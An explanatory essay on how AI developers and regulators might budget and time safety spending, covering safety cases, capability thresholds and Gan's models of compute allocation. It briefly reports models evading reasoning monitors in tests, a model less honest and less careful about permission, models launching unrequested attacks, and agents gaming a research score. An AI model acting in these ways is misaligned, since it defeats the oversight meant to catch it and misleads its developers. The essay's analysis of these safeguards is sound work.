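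Risk can also build up when the only limit is on each change. If the developer allowed every new model to be up to 20% riskier than the last, a 2% failure probability could rise to more than 12% after ten models. Nuclear plant owners avoid this by tracking the combined effect of their changes and the plant's total risk. To do the same, an AI developer would need an estimate of its total risk, which is the hardest number for it to produce.

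### Safety cases that change with the model

A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can combine tests, design features and safeguards when no single number is convincing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to decide whether to keep developing a model, as well as whether to release it. This suits systems that can do harm during training.

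In late September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, with safety cases as the goal. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. In alignment training, developers remove faulty tasks and avoid rewarding a model for cheating. For containment, they isolate the model and use versions of it to attack its own test environment. Monitoring should be able to alert a staff member and pause a run before it causes harm. OpenAI also recommends tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested and setting levels at which this would block further progress.

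The guidelines do not cover use of the model inside or outside the company. OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" that it was still working towards. By 18 November, it said it had introduced them and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

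Assessing a model's safety takes staff time. When Anthropic sketched some arguments for AI safety cases, it expected that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages, and hoped it would bound the probability of catastrophe. Outside checks take more staff time. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes four organisations that agreed in November to assess OpenAI's safeguards and the alignment of its models. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, or two person-years of work. OpenAI moved from GPT-6 Astra in early September to a GPT-6.2 Astra that AISI had finished testing by the start of December, so a model can be replaced before a four-month assessment of it is finished.

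Developers could save time by updating only the parts of a safety case that a training run affects, but those parts can include the evidence about safeguards, because a model, unlike the water behind a dam, can become better at getting past them. Many developers monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. OpenAI found that models of the Astra class could evade this kind of monitoring in some tests, mostly when testers told them to, although Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. A safety case that relied on the monitor would need revision even if nobody had changed the monitor. Similarly, proof that an older model couldn't escape a test environment is weak evidence that the environment will contain a model that is better at hacking.

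A completed review can also be wrong. OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October after adding safeguards. Three weeks later, according to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. This is a reason to have outsiders test the case for resuming before training restarts, though that would make every pause longer.

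Some specialists doubt that AI researchers have adapted safety cases well. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on experience in safety assurance to argue for rethinking the foundations of frontier AI safety cases. The term "safety case" can also mislead a board that associates it with aircraft or nuclear plants. OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as the ones in those fields, because new and complex behaviour can emerge at each level of capability.

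### Money held back until the results arrive

A developer that doesn't know how risky its next model will be can hold back part of the budget until it has tested the model. Suppose the invented developer's retrained model has a 90% chance of having a 2% failure probability and a 10% chance of having a 20% one. The developer could commit $60 million now and reserve another $90 million for the large package, to be spent only if tests show the 20% failure probability.

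| Plan | Average of spending and remaining expected loss |
|---|---|
| Always spend $60 million | $193 million |
| Always spend $150 million | $245 million |
| Spend $60 million, plus $90 million if the tests show the higher risk | $182 million |

The reserve is better than always buying the large package by $63 million, but better than always buying the middle one by only $11 million. If the tests missed half of the dangerous models, the $11 million gain would fall to $5.5 million. Keeping a reserve also costs money, because engineers and chips that are available at short notice can't be fully committed elsewhere. If this cost were 10% of the reserve, it would use up $9 million of the $11 million.

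The developer must also keep the model out of use while it spends the reserve. At a failure probability of 20%, moving from the middle package to the large one removes $200 million of expected loss a year. If the new safeguards took three months to build and the model were already in service, the developer would lose $50 million of that benefit. Managers may be tempted to explain away a bad result that would delay a release and cost another $90 million. They can reduce the temptation by agreeing in advance which results will trigger the spending.

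Holding money back works better for the tests themselves, because testers can decide within hours whether to continue. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that runs a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough. A developer could use the same approach to avoid spending more of its testing budget on questions it has already answered.

### Spending triggered by capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* links some safety spending to what a model can do. A model that reaches the High level in a dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before release. One that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't intend to release it.

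The company applied the second rule in August 2026. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, and it extended live monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring required extra computing power and that OpenAI had to rebuild its research environments to stricter standards. A significant number of jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them. OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It called the costs and delays to its frontier research significant but gave no total.

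A threshold has a clear advantage over a fixed yearly budget because spending can change when the model does. EU rules require OpenAI to consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities. The second requirement is likely to matter more because releases are only weeks or months apart.

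A capability threshold can miss added risk from a model's behaviour. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because internal alignment tests found it less honest and less careful about permission than GPT-6 Astra. A rule based only on hacking skill would have treated the two models as equally safe if they were equally skilled, so a developer also needs triggers based on behaviour.

Thresholds can also take effect too late. The breach of Hugging Face came in July, before OpenAI made its August determination about Astra, and the incident prompted part of the extra spending. Testers may also underestimate a model. AISI found that giving agents more computing power changes which tasks they can complete, so a model that falls just short of a threshold when tested on a small computing budget might pass it on a larger one. The developer can allow for this by setting the threshold lower, but it will then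 pay for strict controls on some models that turn out not to need them.

### The case for reusing old evidence

Asset-management methods still partly fit retrained AI models, because successive models often share data, methods and even most of their training. OpenAI hopes to use the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra for further reinforcement learning, which would make the next version a modification of a known system. Test designs and lessons from failures also carry over. AISI says that information from earlier incidents was valuable for assessing GPT-6 Astra, but also that nobody has a reliable way to spot failures that earlier models never had.

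Reliability researchers have looked for ways to use such similarities. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* (Zhao, Littlewood, Povyakalo, Strigini and Wright, 2018) draws on how earlier, similar systems performed in use. If a development process has repeatedly produced dependable systems, that record is some evidence about its next product. But it is hard to judge whether the new product is similar enough to the old ones for their record to apply.

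An AI developer could estimate how often retraining introduces a serious fault by testing its models before and after each run and recording the results. Suppose it has checked 20 retrainings and found no serious faults. If it initially considered every fault rate equally likely, it should now put the chance of a serious fault in the next run at 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. This is close to the 5% doubt that made the average failure probability six times higher in the earlier example. After 200 clean retrainings, the chance would be about 0.5%, and the average failure probability would be about 1.5 in 10,000. Developers make many smaller training runs between releases and could add those to the record, as long as they don't treat a minor adjustment as evidence about a much larger run.

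Regulators of aircraft and medical software already manage frequent change. When an aircraft manufacturer modifies flight software, its engineers analyse which functions the change affects, then repeat the relevant checks. The method can fail if that analysis is incomplete. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing gave an automatic control system more power over the aircraft. The US transport department's inspector general later found that key engineers at the aviation regulator did not know about the change. Two of the aircraft crashed after the system activated wrongly, killing 346 people. Flight software is also much easier to analyse than an AI model, because engineers can trace a change through its code.

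The US Food and Drug Administration lets the manufacturer of software that learns submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the updates it intends to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application each time. This works best for a narrow task, such as finding strokes on brain scans, because the manufacturer can recheck each version against thousands of scans with known diagnoses.

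Nobody could write such a plan for everything a frontier model does, but a developer could write one for specific dangers it already knows how to test. The developer might promise, for instance, that a new model will complete unrequested attacks no more often than the last one in the same simulation. Under that limit, OpenAI would have had to reduce GPT-6 Astra's rate from 29.2% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3% before release, or persuade whoever had approved the plan that its safeguards compensated for the higher rate.

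## When to spend and where the computing power comes from

A developer that has decided how much to spend on safety still has to decide when to spend it. Early research protects every later model, as long as its results carry over. But researchers who wait can draw on knowledge of the systems that will actually be dangerous, and better tools may make their work cheaper.

Suppose the invented developer could buy research that removes 30% of its accident risk from the day it is finished. The expected loss is $200 million a year, and the developer plans five years ahead. Research finished today removes $300 million of expected loss. After a two-year wait, only three years of risk are left, so the research would have to remove 50% of the risk to achieve the same reduction. The required percentage is lower if most of the risk comes late. If the expected loss were $100 million in each of the first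 two years and $800 million in total over the last three, research finished after two years would only have to remove 37.5% of the remaining risk.

### Arguments for early and late research

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the general arguments for working early and for waiting in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). His main reason for waiting is that people who work long before a danger arrives can't tell which problems will matter, so they may solve the wrong ones. But some work is best done early, such as steering a field while it is still small, or training and recruiting the people who will do the later research.

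Cotton-Barratt added an argument for early work in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). Nobody knows when the danger will come, but one person's work today adds more if it comes soon, when only today's few researchers will have worked on it, than if it comes late, after many more have joined them. Suppose returns are logarithmic, and researchers will have done 100 years of work if the danger comes soon but 1,000 if it comes late. An extra year of work is then worth ten times as much if the danger comes soon. It makes sense to prepare for an early danger unless it is less than a tenth as likely as a late one.

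### A yearly spending rate for one funder

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a model that turns such arguments into a yearly budget. They wrote it for philanthropists who want the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. The funder starts with a sum of money and earns a return on whatever it doesn't spend. It can spend on safety research or on gaining influence over AI developers.

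Each kind of spending builds up a stock. With Cook's preferred values, the stock of research *R* changes each year by

*x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*,

where *x* is that year's spending on research. Doubling *x* adds only 23% more new research, which is a reason to spread spending over many years. About 3% of existing research goes out of date each year. Influence fades much faster, losing half its value in under three years, and gets more expensive as others compete for it.

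Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. The user also enters a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest average chance of success across the possible arrival dates. The next table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

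| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

A hard problem calls for the fastest spending if AGI is close and the slowest if it is far away, because the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. While the world is badly prepared, a little more research barely changes that chance, so a funder with time to spare does better by saving until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve.

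At the time, these funders were spending at most 3% a year. Cook later replaced the single guesses with ranges for nearly all the inputs and looked for a rate that did well across those ranges. The best fixed rate was 4–6% a year. This is a better guide than any one cell of the table, although it came from few simulations.

The model's roughly 40 inputs are weak. Cook admits spending "at least five minutes" thinking about each, and sometimes no more. The estimate of the funders' wealth was badly wrong within weeks, because it included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. In the model, a funder with much less money saves more at first, so the recommended spending rate would have fallen too.

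A deeper objection is that the model assumes a single funder controls all the money, while real funders decide separately. If the others are saving too much, a small funder that wants to correct the total should spend everything now rather than 5% a year.

The model also leaves out how developers would react to the funder's spending. It assumes that AGI arrives on the same date whatever the funder does, and that nobody else's safety work changes. But a company might cut its own research when a foundation offers to pay for it. If it cut 50 cents for every dollar the foundation spent, the foundation's spending would add about 19% less research each year than the model predicts. Cook and Corlouer consider the poor treatment of outside research the model's biggest weakness.

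A developer also can't save unused computing time for later, the way a foundation can save money for next year. The developer has to decide each month which other use to take chips from for safety research.

### Gan's model of a developer's chips

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models this choice. The developer starts with AI that can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, the developer takes 18 months to build AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. It gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold over the 18 months.

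The pace of capability research is

*φ* × (computing power used for capability research)^*ε*.

The number *φ* measures how much the current model helps with research, and it rises tenfold over the 18 months. The exponent *ε*, which Gan sets at one half, measures how strongly the pace depends on chips. Halving research's share of the chips therefore slows the pace to about 71% of what it would otherwise be. Because the supply of chips keeps growing, the developer would finish only 4.1 months late.

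The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, the chance per month that it happens if it hasn't already, is

(*h* + *k* × pace) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the risk of each month spent at a given capability level, and *k* is the risk of each step up in capability. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both risks. In Gan's base case, spending 5% of computing power on safety halves the hazard about every eight months.

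Slowing down adds to the total monthly risk but not to the total step risk. Suppose a capability level carries a 1% risk per month, and training the next model adds 2%. The total is about 5% if the developer spends three months at that level and about 8% if it spends six. The step adds 2% in both cases because the developer trains the same stronger model.

A slower pace therefore helps only if the developer learns enough in the extra time. In this example, the additional safety research would have to reduce both risks by more than 37.5% to bring the total back below 5%. Similarly, in Gan's model, cutting capability research would by itself raise the risk of catastrophe if safety research were less than about 16% as productive as the base case assumes.

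### Early safety work paid for by customers

In Gan's main comparison, customers give up 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months of average service. Capability research keeps its 50%, so no model arrives late.

The developer could use what customers give up to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 14.8% throughout. Or it could do more of the safety work early, starting with more than a third of its computing power and cutting back in stages to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Customers give up the same amount under both plans. The next table shows the chance of catastrophe under each plan, for three assumptions about the risk at full speed.

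| Plan | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% | Full-speed risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 25% | 10% |
| Constant 14.8% for safety | 58% | 16% | 6% |
| Most safety work early | 51% | 14% | 5% |

Early safety research does better because the knowledge gained protects against nearly all the risk still to come. It also takes less service away from customers, because the developer has fewer chips and worse models at the start, so each percentage point of computing power would have provided less service.

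The second reason depends on an assumption that favours early spending. In Gan's base case, how much the developer learns from safety research depends on the research's share of the computing power, not the number of chips. The developer therefore learns no more from a 10% share at the end than at the start, although the share contains eight times as many chips by then. If the part of safety research that uses chips instead improved with the square root of their number, the growth in computing power would no longer favour early work, but the first reason would still apply.

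These probabilities are assumptions. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. Gan bases the assumed effectiveness of safety research on the same example, which puts the risk at 40% with much stricter safety rules. Gan interprets this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research to match. If such a pause left the risk at 50% instead of 40%, the early plan would leave it at 58% instead of 51%. If the pause left it at 30%, the early plan would leave it at 43%. The model shows what follows if safety research works this well, but provides no evidence that it does.

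The paper is also a preprint from November 2026, so other economists have had little time to check it. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, then checked the output personally.

### Should customers or capability research pay?

The developer could instead take the chips from capability research. Customers would keep their share, and safety knowledge would have longer to build up before each new capability level. But customers would wait longer for better models, and for the chips they could have once the development period ends and capability research no longer needs them.

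If safety already gets 14.8% of computing power, taken from customers, then moving another percentage point to safety from capability research delays completion by about three days and removes 25% more risk than taking the point from customers. Capability research is therefore the better source if customers would lose less than 1.25 times as much from the delay as from giving up the point.

That cost depends on how much computing power customers can use once development ends. If they can use everything not reserved for safety, or 95%, the delay costs them 1.68 times as much, so they should give up the chips themselves. If they can use no more than the 45% they had at the start, it costs them only 0.94 times as much, so capability research should pay. The two sources are equally good at 63.5%. (This is a share that customers could use afterwards, not a recommended share for safety.)

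Anthropic's accounts may change the answer about where computing power for safety should come from. The larger the share that capability research already has, the less a cut of one percentage point slows it. In Gan's calculations, once capability research has more than about 64% of the computing power, safety's share should come from it, however much customers could use later. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its computing bill on paying customers in the first half of 2026, so at least 73% went to other uses. Gan concludes that Anthropic should slow capability research to free computing power for extra safety work, especially since it already has more demand than it can serve.

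The 73% figure overstates capability research because it includes free users, internal use and safety work. The estimate of $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use gives a share of about 66%, just above the threshold. In 2025 the company's share of spending outside paying customers was at least 62%, just below the threshold. A rule based on these accounts could have given a different result within a year.

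The result also depends on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. Gan assumes that the value grows with the square root of the amount of service. If it grew with the fourth root, some of the computing power should come from capability research even if customers could use every freed chip. If it grew with the three-quarters power, the computing power should come from customer service even if customers could use none of the freed chips. Gan cites evidence that customers' use of language models changes roughly in proportion to price, which suggests that extra service loses value quickly and favours taking chips from research. But these are short-run estimates, and customers may respond differently over several years.

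As customers give up more chips, each remaining chip becomes more valuable to them. Once they have lost about 30% of the value of their services, the next chip should come from capability research, even if customers could later use all of capability research's chips.

### Setting a share before anyone knows what works

A regulator may have to set the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities that differ in how productive the research is, whether it still works on stronger models, whether it also improves capability, and whether the danger continues after development ends. Gan uses minimax regret to choose fixed shares, measuring regret in percentage points of catastrophe risk.

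In the ten of 13 cases where safety research doesn't improve capability, the chosen shares do at most 0.15 points worse than the best fixed shares the regulator could have picked with full knowledge. More productive research lowers the risk under every choice but barely changes which choice is best. This supports setting a minimum safety share now instead of waiting for better evidence.

The other three cases differ because safety research also speeds up capability research. Customers then get better models sooner and lose less, so the regulator could have asked for more safety work for the same loss to customers. If customers can use all the freed chips after development ends, the largest regret is 5.9 points. Learning in advance whether safety work improves capability would remove that regret, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. A regulator with money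 for one study should therefore find out how much safety work helps capability.

Even with low regret, the chosen shares leave a 99% chance of catastrophe if the danger continues after development ends. Gan compares the fixed shares only with other fixed shares, so the regret leaves out the nearly 7 points the developer could gain by doing more of the safety work early.

### How much does research speed depend on chips?

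In Gan's analysis, whether computing power for safety research should come from customers or from capability research depends partly on *ε*, the exponent that links research speed to chips. If only *ε* varies, the computing power should come from capability research when *ε* is below 0.31, regardless of how much customers can use later, and always from customers when *ε* is above 0.85. Gan assumes a value of 0.5, which lies between these limits.

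An 11-week METR study, published in November 2026, offers a rough test by examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It adds that the 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

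This supports a different part of Gan's equation. If AI assistance explains most of the acceleration, *φ* is rising, as Gan assumes. To measure *ε*, researchers would have to compare progress with more and fewer chips while keeping AI assistance the same.

We can still make a rough estimate by assuming that progress depends on researchers' output and computing power, with exponents that add up to one. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that overall progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. Since 3.5^0.55 is about 2, the exponent on researchers' output is 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for computing power, close to Gan's 0.5.

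The later figures suggest a higher exponent on chips. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. If that sped up progress only 1.9-fold, something other than researchers' output must be holding progress back, and the exponent would be about 0.74. With the 1.4-fold estimate, the exponent would be about 0.86, just above the point at which customers should pay in every case.

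These estimates are too crude to set policy. People often overestimate their own productivity gains, and the staff were describing the newest model, while the 1.9 figure covers a whole year. If their true gain was 3.5-fold, a 1.9-fold speedup gives an exponent of 0.49, almost exactly Gan's figure. Still, a higher exponent favors taking chips from customers, while Anthropic's large research share favors taking them from research. With an exponent of 0.74 and a 73% research share, Gan's formula gives a delay of 0.09 months for each point taken from research, close to the level at which the answer changes.

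Outsiders can't easily improve on this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing the causes of the speedup could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

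*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how slower growth in computing power would slow growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The paper doesn't settle the question either, because a developer that moves chips from capability research to safety reduces capability research's share of the computing power but doesn't slow growth in the total supply.

The speed of progress matters less than *ε* for deciding who should pay. Gan's threshold stays between about 61% and 64% whether development takes 9, 18 or 36 months. But faster progress leaves less time for the early safety work recommended in the model. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the fastest earlier pace with AI as a plausible cause. Informed forecasters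 had expected less. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A developer that timed its early safety work by such a forecast could already be late.

### Can a regulator cap both risk and delay?

A safety share fixes how much effort goes into safety but lets the risk vary. The AI Futures Project has also proposed capping the risk itself, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. A regulator would also want to limit any resulting delay, because a rival could overtake a developer that slows down too much. The project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

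Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines when a developer can meet both a risk ceiling and a deadline. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard about 57 times the ceiling, so the developer would have to halve it about 5.8 times. In the base case, each halving takes 2.9 months with every chip used for safety work, so the developer needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, the usual 18 plus 12 months of permitted delay.

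The two limits therefore cannot both be met if safety research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as the base case assumes. At half the base-case productivity, even a developer that did nothing but safety research would need about 34 months. The regulator would have to accept either more risk or a longer delay.

The developer also needs time to build the final model, so 57% may not be enough. Gan proposes that it spend the first months entirely on safety research and then follow its normal development path. Starting later means that path needs a smaller share of the developer's chips. After a year, the supply of chips has quadrupled, so one eighth of it provides as much computing power as one half did originally. The developer can use the spare chips for more safety work. This plan meets both limits if productivity is at least about 69% of the base case, close to the minimum that any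 plan would need.

At that productivity, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, but customers get no service for the first two years and lose 13% of the value of their services over five years. A company with no customer revenue for two years would need someone else to pay for its chips. If safety research is as productive as in the base case, the initial safety period can be as short as 7.5 months, and customers lose about 4% over five years. Evidence that safety research works could therefore greatly reduce customers' losses.

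A 1% monthly ceiling is also less strict than it sounds. A developer that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would have about a 26% chance of catastrophe over that period. The regulator would need assessors who could distinguish a 1% monthly risk from a 2% one with no data from past catastrophes.

Minimum shares are easier to check because assessors can count chips. The AI Futures Project's example reserves 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. In Gan's model, cutting research from 50% to 5% of computing power would initially slow it to about a third of its previous pace. The regulator would know how the developer was using its chips but not how much risk remained.

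### When AI does the safety research

If AI can do safety research, that research could become much cheaper. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude agents worked largely by themselves on how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. This resembles the problem people may one day face in supervising AI that is more capable than they are. Researchers measure success by the *performance gap recovered*. A score of 0% means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 100% means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

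Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap, while the agents recovered 97% using about $18,000 of computing power. That sum would pay a researcher who costs $500,000 a year for about two weeks.

The task suited the agents unusually well because a computer could score each attempt, so they could try many ideas and keep whatever worked. Even so, some found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and Anthropic found no significant improvement when it tried the agents' best method on one of its production models. Many safety questions have no reliable score, such as whether a model would behave differently if it could detect that nobody was watching.

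Developers have a reason to wait if research will be cheaper later. The hypothetical developer in the opening example could justify a two-year delay if later research was at least 1.67 times as effective. The agents recovered about four times as much of the gap as the humans did. If AI improved all safety research that much, the developer should save some of its budget for better agents. But it should still pay early for what those agents will need, including realistic test environments and scoring methods they can't easily cheat. This is close to Ord's advice to build the ability to do research first and leave narrowly targeted work until later.

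Gan's recommendation to start early could also be wrong. In the base case, the balance can shift towards later safety work only if the productivity of safety research more than roughly triples over the 18 months. The experiment found a fourfold difference, but that figure can't be put into the model directly because Gan measures productivity by how much research lowers the risk of catastrophe, and nobody knows how much a higher score on the experiment's task would lower it.

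AI can speed up capability research as well as safety research. If it doubled the speed of both, the developer would reach each capability level in half the time, with the same safety knowledge as before. The total monthly risk would fall because each level would last half as long, but the step risk would not. The developer would have more safety knowledge at each level only if AI sped up safety research more than capability research.

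Automation also moves a safety team's spending from salaries to computing power, which capability researchers and customers want too. A fixed share of computing power that was generous for a team of humans could become the main limit on a team of AI agents.

People still have to check the results, especially if the agents might make mistakes or deliberately mislead them. If checking one result takes two days, ten researchers can check 25 a week. Once the agents produce more than that, the developer gains more from hiring reviewers or building better checking tools than from giving the agents more chips.
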